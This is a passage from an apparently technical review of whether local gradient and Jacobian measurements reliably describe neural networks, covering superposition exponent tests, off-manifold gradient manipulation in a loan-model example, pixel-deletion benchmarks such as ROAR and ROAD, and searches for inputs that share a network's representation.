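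The Jacobian can still be accurate at short range. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes an experiment that displaced a token's representation by various small distances. In the model's middle layers, the resulting displacement grew as the initial distance to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, very close to the 1 that a linear response implies. Giglemiani and colleagues also describe the first part of their response curves as linear, although its slope is low. The two findings are compatible if the Jacobian correctly predicts the weak response on the plateau but not the jump at its edge.

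Larger interventions can have less regular effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) studies steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the multiple until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate multiples worsened performance, but larger ones produced a new, stable pattern of behaviour. Extrapolating from a weak intervention would have missed both the collapse and the recovery.

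### Why a quadratic measure misses the pattern

How far a plateau extends also depends on the direction of the perturbation. Many researchers believe that language models represent more features, or concepts, than their activations have dimensions. This is possible if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Because of the overlap, every active feature produces faint false signals of others. To compute with such features, a model must suppress the false signals while still responding to real ones.

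Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, reasoned that a model with this kind of error correction should respond sooner to a change along one feature's direction than to a mixture of two. To test this, they rotated an activation a towards a direction d without changing its length:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d⊥/‖d⊥‖.

Here α is the angle of rotation and d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. They altered the activation at layer 2 and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 starting activations. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the maximum movement each direction produced and set the threshold at half the smaller maximum.

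To find candidate feature directions, the researchers compared average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They call the difference a contrastive direction. Then they rotated activations towards mixtures of two such directions, with a mixing angle φ that runs from 0° for the first direction to 90° for the second. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the separate directions and α(φ) is the angle for a mixture, they fitted the curve

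(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

This curve is a superellipse. It is an ellipse when p = 2 and bulges outwards towards a square as p grows. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°, an equal mixture also breaks it at 30° when p = 2. The mixture's angle rises to about 31.5° when p = 2.3, approaching 45° as p grows without limit.

The table gives the fitted exponents for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a few active components, and from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with the largest effect on a later layer. The last three rows are controls. Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most, and random differences are averages of differences between unrelated activations.

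| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result held in all six models tested, which came from different developers and had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It also held when the researchers changed the layer, the threshold or the measure of response. As they gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2. The result for MELBO is less certain, because its interval almost reaches 2. The effect is modest even for contrastive directions, a difference of about 1.5° in the example above.

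A measure based on a single Jacobian can't express this pattern. To first order, a change v moves the later activation by a squared distance

q(v) = vᵀJᵀJv,

which is quadratic in v. Within the plane of two directions, all changes with the same value of q lie on an ellipse, and in the researchers' model of the response this means p = 2. Choosing another measure of distance for the later activation changes the matrix between vᵀ and v but leaves the formula quadratic.

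The limitation also follows from a simple identity. If d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, every quadratic q satisfies

q((d₁ + d₂)/√2) + q((d₁ − d₂)/√2) = q(d₁) + q(d₂).

The two equal mixtures have the same average sensitivity as the two original directions, so a quadratic measure can't make both original directions stand out from both mixtures. It also can't have more independent sensitive directions than the activation has dimensions, but superposition requires more features than dimensions.

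A fitted p above 2 could come from a tilted ellipse. If d₁ and d₂ move the later activation in directions that are not perpendicular, the activation is less sensitive to one mixture of them than to the other, and a fit to that mixture alone could give p above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied φ only from 0° to 90°, which covers mixtures that add d₁ and d₂ but not those that subtract them. A tilt is unlikely to explain the average over 318 contrastive pairs, since most of them would have to tilt the same way, and p averaged only 2.05 for the random differences. Testing mixtures that subtract d₁ and d₂ as well would settle whether a tilt explains the result for each pair.

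The researchers also tried their method on a small artificial network whose features they knew. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. The exponents in language models may therefore be low because contrastive directions match the real features imperfectly.

The exponent is weaker evidence about the cause of the plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could come from broad basins, regions from which later layers return activations to a usual path without correcting individual features. Two other experiments fit this explanation. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that an added vector's effect along its own direction decayed exponentially over later layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that displaced activations also tended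 to return to their usual path, although this varied with the layer and the displacement.

Earlier comparisons of directions also depended heavily on the choice of control. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that directions towards other real activations were more sensitive than random ones. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then developed a better random baseline, after which Heimersheim wrote that the baseline might explain much of the difference. The random differences in the 2026 experiment are a stricter control because they share the statistical properties of real activations.

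### Averaging local measurements

Derivative methods can use more than one Jacobian. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over many prompts and token positions. This gives a direction for each token that indicates how strongly an activation promotes that token in the output. These directions also work for steering, so an average of local measurements can be useful over larger distances.

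But Ferreira da Silva reported in a 2026 post that Jacobian-lens directions in Qwen3.6-27B did not pass the exponent test, while contrastive directions in the same model did. The test used 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words, because few of the English directions were close enough to perpendicular. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the result as a reason to trust the Jacobian lens less, but also to trust their own test less, since the lens otherwise seems to work well.

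Averaging slopes over sampled inputs can fail when the output changes mostly within narrow boundaries. Suppose an output stays at 0 as x rises from −1 to 0, climbs steadily to 1 by x = 0.01, and stays at 1 until x = 1. The slope is 100 in the boundary, which covers 0.5% of the range, and 0 everywhere else, so the average slope is 0.5. But a random sample of 100 inputs has about a 61% chance of missing the boundary, and the estimated slope would then be 0.

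*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* describes the alternative of fitting one linear function to the outputs for a whole distribution of inputs. In this example, the fitted slope is about 0.75, and the estimate does not depend on sampling the boundary. The fit shows that the output changes across the range, but the fitted slope is wrong at every individual input.

### Which measurements would settle it

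How far a local measurement needs to hold depends on the question. For whether a classifier ignores the background, the relevant distance is between a photograph and the same photograph with another background. An investigator can compute the Jacobian at the original photograph, then measure the model's actual response at a series of distances up to the full change.

The investigator should calculate the ratio r_η separately for different directions instead of only averaging over random ones. The most useful directions are those with the largest singular values, null directions, and directions towards other real inputs. In a null direction the predicted response is zero, so the ratio is undefined and the investigator has to report the actual response. The investigator can also compute the cosine between Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x) and Ju to check whether the representation moves in the predicted direction.

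Recomputing the Jacobian at points along the line from one input to another shows where the local description changes. If the Jacobian is constant along the whole line, the linear prediction of how the output changes between the two inputs is exact. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) uses a related measure for models that predict brain responses, treating greater variation in the Jacobian across inputs as a sign of greater nonlinearity.

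Comparing two models, or two directions, requires whole response curves. Suppose that a perturbation of size η produces a response of η in one direction and η² in another. The first response is twice as large at η = 0.5 and half as large at η = 2, so which direction has the larger effect depends on η. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) makes this argument about steering, where researchers had used a single strength to compare a direction's effect in chat with its effect when the model works as an agent. The ratio of the two effects is a property of the model, independent of the chosen strength, only if the two response curves are proportional.

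The local side would be right about a particular model and input if the predicted size and direction of the output change matched the measured ones for every relevant change to the input, out to the required distance. It would support the critics if the output barely changed at first and then jumped, or changed steeply and then leveled off. This is practical to check. Szymkowiak and colleagues' procedure takes 34,816 runs of the encoder per photograph, plus 256 calculations with the Jacobian, and they did all their experiments on one consumer graphics card.

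Neighbouring distances in that procedure differ by a factor of about 1.8, so it could miss a response that rises and falls between them. An investigator can add finer steps wherever the response starts to depart from the prediction. Untested directions are a harder problem, because sampling some directions cannot rule out a sharp change in the others. A certificate can rule out a change of label in every direction, but only within its radius.

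## Whether responses to unnatural inputs count as evidence

A classifier in use would almost never receive a photograph with a grey square over part of it, a noise-like metamer or a photograph moved a short way along a gradient. These inputs lie off the data manifold, where the network had no training examples to fit. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that even an ideal classifier has no defined answer there. It would compare how probable an image is under each category, and off the manifold those probabilities are all zero or undefined.

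Some researchers treat responses to unnatural inputs as artefacts. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, object that blurring or recolouring part of a photograph tests how the classifier handles images unlike its training data, when the investigator wants to know which parts of the photograph mattered. The opposing view is that a network computes an output for every possible list of pixel values, so its response to a strange one is a fact about the network. These responses matter when a sensor fails, a clerk mistypes a number or an attacker chooses the input.

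Inputs that are off the manifold can look ordinary, such as adversarial examples and many of the images that Level Set Traversal produces.

### Two models with the same predictions and different gradients

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved how little a model's behaviour on realistic inputs determines its gradients. Suppose that inputs have D coordinates and that realistic inputs lie on a smooth surface S with only d dimensions. Take any classifier g with bounded derivatives and any target map h. Then there is a second classifier g̃ that gives the same output as g everywhere on S, and whose gradient satisfies

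(1/D) Σᵢ (∂g̃(x)/∂xᵢ − hᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

at every x on S. The proof rescales the gradient and the target so that no entry is larger than 0.5 in size. Since the two classifiers agree on every realistic input, they have the same training, validation and test error.

The proof uses coordinates in which d directions run along the surface and D − d point away from it. The outputs on S fix the derivatives along the surface but not those away from it, so one can add a term to g that is zero on S and has any chosen slope away from it. The error is then zero in D − d coordinates and at most 1 in each of the remaining d, which gives the bound. For the cylinder function, suppose every realistic input has x₃ = 0. Then x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + 1000x₃ agree on all realistic inputs, but their gradients at (3, 4, 0) are (6, 8, 0) and (6, 8, 1000). The second function responds most strongly to x₃, which the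 first ignores.

If digits lie on a 10-dimensional surface among 1,024 pixels, the bound is just under 0.01. That is a close match for a map that covers much of the image, but not for a very sparse one. A target with ten entries of 0.5 and zeros elsewhere has a mean square of only 0.002, so a blank map would satisfy the bound.

Anders and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bank that decides on loans. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, income is on a similar scale, and the original weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third feature with a weight of zero. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so the combination 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this combination to the score changes no decision, but it changes the weights, which are also the gradient of the score:

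| Model | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Altered | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

A man with an income of 1 pays taxes of 0.4. The original model gives him a score of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and the altered model gives him 0.9 + 400.1 − 400 = 1. A woman with the same income scores −0.8 under both. The logistic function converts these scores to a 73% chance of approval for him and 31% for her. Gender makes up 90% of the total weight in the original model and less than 0.1% in the altered one, so anyone reading the altered model's gradient would conclude that the bank decides on financial grounds.

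Editing an application by hand would expose the discrimination in both models. Changing only the applicant's gender moves the score by 1.8 in each model, and the result is still a realistic application. The two models differ greatly when income changes but taxes do not, which makes the application unrealistic.

The altered gradient still correctly describes the altered model. If a clerk enters the man's taxes as 0.41 instead of 0.40, his score falls by 10 and his chance of approval drops from 73% to about 0.01%. The same error would not change the original model's output. The gradient therefore misleads an auditor asking why the bank turned down a correctly completed application, but it is a good warning about applications with errors.

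For image classifiers, Anders and colleagues could not write down the second model directly, so they trained it to keep its outputs close to the original model's and to make its gradient map resemble a picture of the number 42. On test images from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the manipulated maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The same model also produced misleading maps under gradient times input and integrated gradients.

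### Projecting onto the manifold

If two models agree everywhere on the surface, their derivatives along it must also agree. Anders and colleagues therefore propose keeping only the part of the map that lies along the surface. The corrected map is P∇g(x), where P is the matrix that projects onto the tangent space, the set of directions that run along the surface at x.

In the loan example, the tangent directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0.4). Projecting either model's weights onto them gives about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so gender dominates. On images, projection also made the manipulated maps look much like the originals. A developer who knew about the projection could try to manipulate the projected map too, but Anders and colleagues had much less success when they tried this.

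Nobody knows the tangent space of real photographs, so the researchers had to estimate it. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training data. CIFAR-10 images are too far apart for that, so they trained an autoencoder to reconstruct each image from a short list of numbers, and kept the directions in which the reconstruction changed most. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards, and they expected ImageNet to be difficult and to require a lot of computation.

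Projection also discards information. The loan model's projected map no longer shows the model's extreme sensitivity to mistyped taxes. The original model gives taxes a weight of zero, but its projected map gives them 0.034 because taxes and income always change together.

Methods that remove features require the same choice. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing missing features independently and replacing them with values that fit the remaining features, and note that the two agree only if the features are independent. Suppose that average income and taxes are zero and that gender is unrelated to them. For an applicant with an income of 1, the Shapley value with independent replacement describes the formulas the models compute, and assigns taxes 0 in the original model and −400 in the altered one. Replacement that fits the other features describes how the models treat real applicants,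 and assigns income and taxes 0.05 each in both models because either figure can be calculated from the other.

### What ordinary training leaves behind

Few developers deliberately make gradients misleading, so it matters more whether ordinary training does so by accident. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured the length of a gradient's projection onto the tangent space as a fraction of its full length. They used an autoencoder to generate digits that lie exactly on a known 10-dimensional surface in the 1,024-dimensional pixel space. A random direction in that pixel space has a fraction of about 0.1.

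For a network with over 99% test accuracy, an average fraction of 0.31 of the gradient's length lay along the manifold. The fraction was 0.40 for gradient times input and 0.68 for the gradient of an adversarially trained network. Because squared lengths add, a fraction of 0.31 leaves about 90% of the gradient's squared length off the manifold, mostly because so many directions lead off it. That 90% is spread over 1,014 directions and the remaining 10% over only ten, so the average share per direction is smaller off the manifold than along it. To first order, a random step along the manifold would move the output about three times as far as an equally long random step away from it.

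The fraction rose quickly at the start of training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues constructed a problem on which a network makes no test errors even though its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold at nearly half of the inputs. At those inputs, realistic changes have no first-order effect on the network's output, however large the gradient is.

In 600 comparisons between two maps of the same digit, people judged the map with the larger fraction in the tangent space more structured 315 times and the other one 143 times. But a random direction within the tangent space also looks structured, even though it has no connection to the model. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

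Srinivas and colleagues studied the same issue by adding noise. They proved that, for very small noise, a model responds relatively little to off-manifold changes exactly when its gradient lies close to the manifold. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods that discourage sensitivity to small changes, varying the strength of each. At low strengths, the networks responded more to random changes off the manifold than to random changes along it. Increasing the strength steadily reduced the off-manifold response and at first left the response along the manifold almost unchanged. Beyond a certain point, the response along the manifold fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it.

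Srinivas and colleagues argue that realistic changes sometimes alter the correct category, so the ordinary training loss penalizes the network for ignoring them. It does not penalize the network for ignoring changes off the manifold, where there are no training examples. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that too much robustness training produces excessive invariance, although Srinivas and colleagues measured responses to random noise, not to changes of meaning.

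Gradients are therefore a better guide to realistic changes in a moderately robust network than in an ordinary one. That is little help to an auditor who has to examine an ordinary network, since retraining it would produce a different model. The measurements also rely on an autoencoder's estimate of the manifold, and the measured fraction depends on the number of dimensions chosen for that estimate. If the estimated manifold had as many dimensions as the image has pixels, every gradient would lie entirely within it.

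### Deleting pixels and retraining

Researchers commonly check an attribution map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and measuring the loss of accuracy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of that loss can come from the deletion itself. When a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph were replaced with the average colour, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to identify the objects, but the original network could not use it in such unfamiliar images.

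Hooker and colleagues turned this into a benchmark called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). In every training and test image, it deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest, then trains five new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts in the map's favour. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of an image did far better. One averages the squares of the gradients and the other takes their variance.

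Retraining makes grey pixels part of the training data, but it also replaces the model under study, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model uses x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two are always equal in the data. Deleting x₁ ruins this model's predictions, but a model retrained without x₁ uses x₂ and predicts just as well. ROAR would then suggest that x₁ was unimportant, even though the original model used only x₁. *GANMEX* (2020) makes a similar point, that ROAR shows how well a method finds the key features of a dataset rather than those of a particular model.

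A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution map leads to deletions on the object's side, so a retrained network can infer the answer from where pixels are missing. Its accuracy therefore stays high, and the map gets a bad score despite being good.

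Let C be the category, M the mask that marks the deleted pixels, and x′ the image after deletion. Rong and colleagues split the information that x′ carries about the category into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the benchmark is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third can offset it. If deleted pixels all have one reserved colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the leak has its full effect. Rong and colleagues instead fill each gap with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels, which makes the mask hard to recover. Their method, ROAD (Remove and Debias), needs no retraining and cuts computation by up to 99%. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still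 uses it for this purpose.

A simpler trick, blurring attribution maps before scoring them, can improve scores on both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, although some of the improvements were small.

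The likely reason is that blurred maps delete compact regions instead of scattered pixels, which are easy to reconstruct from their neighbours. On photographs of birds, with deletions chosen at random and without using a model, retrained networks were 71% accurate after losing half of the pixels individually and 28% accurate after losing one rectangle of the same area. This bias towards compact regions may partly explain the success of the two noise-based methods, since Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

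### Estimating the artefact without retraining

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, kept the original network and tried to put an upper limit on how much of the lost accuracy could be an artefact. They blurred pixels in order of importance, starting with either the most or the least important. Let F and U be the total accuracy losses in these two cases, each the sum of a loss from missing information and a loss from artefacts.

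Then they repeated the test with masks made for other images and shifted at random. These masks carry no information about the image, so the part of the loss due to missing information should be the same in both orders. The difference between the new losses, Fˢ − Uˢ, therefore estimates the difference in artefacts alone. Since the artefacts in U cannot exceed U itself,

artefacts in F ≤ U + Fˢ − Uˢ.

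If F were 0.12, U 0.02, Fˢ 0.06 and Uˢ 0.05, artefacts would account for at most 0.03, and missing information for at least 0.09. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Brocki and Chung found that this limit on artefacts was small enough to rank four attribution methods, all of which beat a random ranking. The argument assumes that a mask causes equally strong artefacts on the image it was made for and on any other. This assumption may fail when a mask follows an object's outline, because blurring that outline could create a misleading shape.

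Their results conflict with ROAR's. The best of the four methods was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies without squaring them. When Hooker and colleagues tested SmoothGrad with ROAR, it was no better than a random ranking and often worse than a single gradient. The two tests differ in whether they retrain the network and in what they replace the pixels with, so both results may be correct answers to different questions.

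Choosing between such tests requires a network whose relevant pixels are known, and training one on artificial data does not guarantee this. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects at the centre and the edge. It reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre. They therefore set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand. This network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports which colour is most common, so every pixel of those colours is relevant and the background is not.

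Zhang and colleagues built two versions of a model that behave identically on the intended images. One ignores all other colours, while the other responds to them unpredictably, much as a trained network might respond to unfamiliar inputs. They ranked attribution methods by agreement with the known relevant pixels and compared this ranking with those from three common tests. Insertion adds pixels in order of importance, deletion removes them in that order, and Sensitivity-N checks whether the scores of a set of pixels add up to the effect of removing them. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

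| Test | Ignores other colours | Responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This is the clearest evidence that off-manifold behaviour can make a test unreliable, because nothing else differs between the columns. It does not show how large the effect is in trained networks, since the researchers chose how the second network responds to off-manifold inputs. Insertion was also a poor guide in the network without this behaviour, so unfamiliar inputs are not the only problem with insertion.

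Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, looked for the problem in trained networks by testing whether common perturbations give real attribution maps clearly different scores from random maps. The table shows the average difference in scores, on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1. The AlexNet model was trained to distinguish cats from dogs. The last row shows their own method, which fills the removed area with generated content.

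| Replacement for the pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Generated content | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On a vision transformer, blur and average colour separated the maps about as well as generated content did. Cohen and colleagues treat a small gap between a map's score and a random map's score as a fault in the test. Hooker and colleagues also found small gaps, but attributed them to the maps. A small gap alone doesn't show whether the test or the map is at fault, because a map that is no better than random should score about the same as a random map.

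### Filling the gap with realistic content

Chang and colleagues replaced the masked region with content from a generative model, a network that produces plausible images. If r is the masked region, they estimate the classifier's output without it by averaging over possible contents:

p(c | x outside r) = E[p(c | x outside r, x̂ᵣ)],

where the generator draws x̂ᵣ to fit the rest of the photograph. With these fills, they adapted both of Fong and Vedaldi's mask searches. Looking for a small deletion that lowers the score gave more artefacts than looking for a small region that keeps it high. There are many ways to raise the probability of one of the other 999 categories, and adversarial examples exploit the same freedom.

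The best generator produced maps with a smaller share outside the object's bounding box than blur, noise or a constant colour did. This is weak evidence of a better explanation, because the map for a classifier that relies on the background should extend outside the box. In a second test, lowering the score took fewer replaced pixels with the new maps. Chang and colleagues concede that this test may favour their method because it used the same generator for scoring. Maps made with two other ways of filling in from the surrounding image also beat those made with the simple replacements, so the shared generator does not explain the whole advantage.

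The objection to this approach is that the generator now determines what the experiment tests. If a photograph shows a dog's body and the mask covers its head, a good generator will probably paint another dog's head. The classifier's output then stays the same, and the head appears not to matter even if the classifier relied on it. In the loan example, a generator that had learned the tax rule would restore the missing tax figure exactly, so both models would appear to ignore taxes. That correctly shows that the models don't need the tax figure when they have the income, but the altered model does use it. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that existing generators constrain the replacements too heavily, and proposes knockoffs, which are synthetic features that imitate the statistical relations among the real ones.

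Cohen and colleagues control the replacement content more directly. They use the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint the classifier's second most likely category into the 10% to 50% of the image that a saliency map ranks highest. The map does well if the prediction changes to that category. This excludes the bizarre changes that deletion can cause, such as a new label of "jigsaw puzzle". In a study, 22 participants strongly preferred the maps ranked highest by this test to those ranked highest by older tests. However, they judged how convincing the maps looked, which is not evidence of what the classifier used.

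The method also introduces new sources of error. Painting a cat into a patch of lawn may change a classifier's answer from "dog" to "cat" even if the lawn had no influence on the original answer. The method limits fills to 50% of the image because larger ones often succeed simply by adding another object, but smaller ones could do the same. The test is also limited to categories that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 for ResNet and VGG.

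To test whether a classifier ignores a region of an image, an investigator can try several fills, such as grey, blur and the output of two different generators. If the classifier's output changes only with grey, it may be reacting to the grey itself. If its output stays the same with every fill, including realistic ones with visibly different content, a single artefact is unlikely to explain the result.

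## Whether the result describes the model or the search

The inputs that match a photograph's representation may form a surface of more than 100,000 dimensions, and each run of a search returns one point on it. The network determines which inputs match, but the point a run finds also depends on the loss, the starting image, the optimiser and any image generator used. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a collection of such images shows "the model's invariances" or mainly the effects of the search method.

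### Three versions of the same search

*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) tested this by changing one term of the loss. The search starts from random pixels and matches activations in the layer before the category scores. Its loss is nearly the same as that of Mahendran and Vedaldi's search: the mismatch plus λR(x), where the regulariser R steers the search towards a certain kind of image.

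The simplest version has no regulariser, so R = 0. A human-leaning regulariser favours images that make sense to people, for example by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The main results use one that makes the search keep the match while it slightly rotates, rescales and recolours the image. An adversarial regulariser rewards images that look unlike the target. It sets R = −LPIPS(x, x_t), where x_t is the target image and LPIPS estimates how different two images look, using the early layers of another image network, tuned to people's judgements.

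To measure whether people share a network's invariances, the researchers showed online workers a result with the target and the random starting image, and asked which of those two it looked more like. The alignment score is the share of results judged closer to the target. In a second test, workers matched each result to one of three possible targets, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Three workers completed each survey.

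People judged only images from the search without a regulariser. They chose the target 96% of the time for a ResNet18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% of the time for a standard ResNet18. To compare more models and regularisers, Nanda and colleagues replaced the human judges with an average of four versions of LPIPS. LPIPS ranked the models much as people did, but its scores were often far lower. For an adversarially trained VGG16, the score was 39% from people and 4% from LPIPS.

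These are the LPIPS alignment scores for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | No regulariser | Human-leaning regulariser | Adversarial regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| Adversarially trained | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |

The same adversarially trained network appears to share most or almost none of its invariances with people, depending on the regulariser. The individual numbers are rough. The 63% score has a standard deviation of 26 points, and the paper's direct comparison between LPIPS and people gives 87% for the same kind of network and search. But this uncertainty is too small to explain a drop from 79% to 0.3%.

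The last column needs more caution because LPIPS both guided the search and scored the results. The search may have exploited flaws in LPIPS, producing images that score as different but would not look different to people. The published examples look nothing like their targets, even for an adversarially trained ResNet50, but the workers never judged images of this kind.

The table helps explain why earlier papers seemed to contradict each other. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a penalty that favours natural-looking images and found recognisable content in late layers. Feather and colleagues (2019) used no such penalty, and their late-layer metamers were unrecognisable. The difference between 21% and 0% for the standard network is in the same direction. Engstrom and colleagues (2019) also used no penalty, but they studied adversarially trained networks and reported that even late layers matched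 human perception. Their result corresponds to the difference between 63% and 0% in the first column.

### Whether using no regulariser is neutral

Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing models without a regulariser. The adversarial regulariser gives almost every model a score near zero, so the scores can't distinguish between models. The human-leaning regulariser restricts the search to images that already suit human perception, and it also shrinks the differences between models. The adversarially trained ResNet18 scores 40 points more than an adversarially trained InceptionV3 without a regulariser, but only 14 points more with the human-leaning one.

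These are good reasons for using the same simple loss on every model, but they don't make the search neutral. Even without a regulariser, gradient descent favours some solutions over others. Suppose the representation is x₁ + x₂ and the target value is 4. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both numbers equally and stops at (2, 2). From (5, −5), it stops at (7, −3). A method that adjusts only x₁ would go from (0, 0) to (4, 0). All three endpoints match the target exactly.

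*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) gives the general rule that gradient descent, on a linear problem with many exact solutions, converges to the solution closest to its starting point. The paper is about fitting a model's weights, but the algebra is the same when the unknowns are pixels. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) adds that changing one coordinate at a time, or rescaling the gradient steps, may lead to a different solution. Some human-leaning methods use this by taking steps in spatial frequencies instead of pixels, which affects the images they find without adding a term to the loss.

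As in the ImageBind experiment, gradient descent can leave much of the starting image in place, so starting from noise favours results that look like noise. If a linear map turned the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features, gradient descent would leave the starting noise unchanged in the other 2,560 dimensions. The result might look like noise even if the 512 features were exactly the ones people use to recognise objects. Real networks are not linear, and the high scores for adversarially trained ones show that the search can remove most of the visible noise. The standard network's score of 0% is strong evidence that it represents some noise-like images the same way as a photograph, but weak evidence that most matching images look like noise.

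Nanda and colleagues report that the starting image generally had little effect on their scores. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), however, describes the result of such a search as strongly dependent on its random start. Both can be right, since different noise can produce different images with the same average score. But Nanda and colleagues' published check compares only strong and weak noise, so it can't show what would happen if the search started from a photograph. It also uses the adversarial regulariser, with which most scores were already close to zero.

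### Looking for the most different image

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, search for inputs that differ as much as possible from a reference image while one unit in the network keeps responding to them. Let a(x) be the representation at a chosen stage, u(x) the activation of a unit further on, and x* the reference image. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, has two objectives:

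maximise ‖a(x) − a(x*)‖ and minimise |u(x) − u(x*)|.

The method "stretches" the representation and "squeezes" the change in the unit's response. In the main experiments, the unit was one of ResNet50's category scores, such as the score for "cup", and the stretched representation was the pixels, a middle layer or a late layer.

The search needs no gradients. A generator trained on natural images turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random lists and tries 50 at a time. One picture ranks above another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. If neither does, the picture whose unit activation is closer to the reference value ranks higher. The algorithm uses the best 30% to generate the next lists, for up to 500 rounds, which take about two minutes. Because the method needs only the responses of units, Tausani and colleagues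 hope that neuroscientists will use it on living brains.

The method preserves the unit's response only approximately. In one test on an adversarially trained ResNet50, the activation fell by 34% on average. The reference images had been optimised to excite the unit as strongly as possible, so the response usually remained stronger than the response to 99.9% of natural photographs. The unit therefore tolerates the change only in the sense that it still responds strongly.

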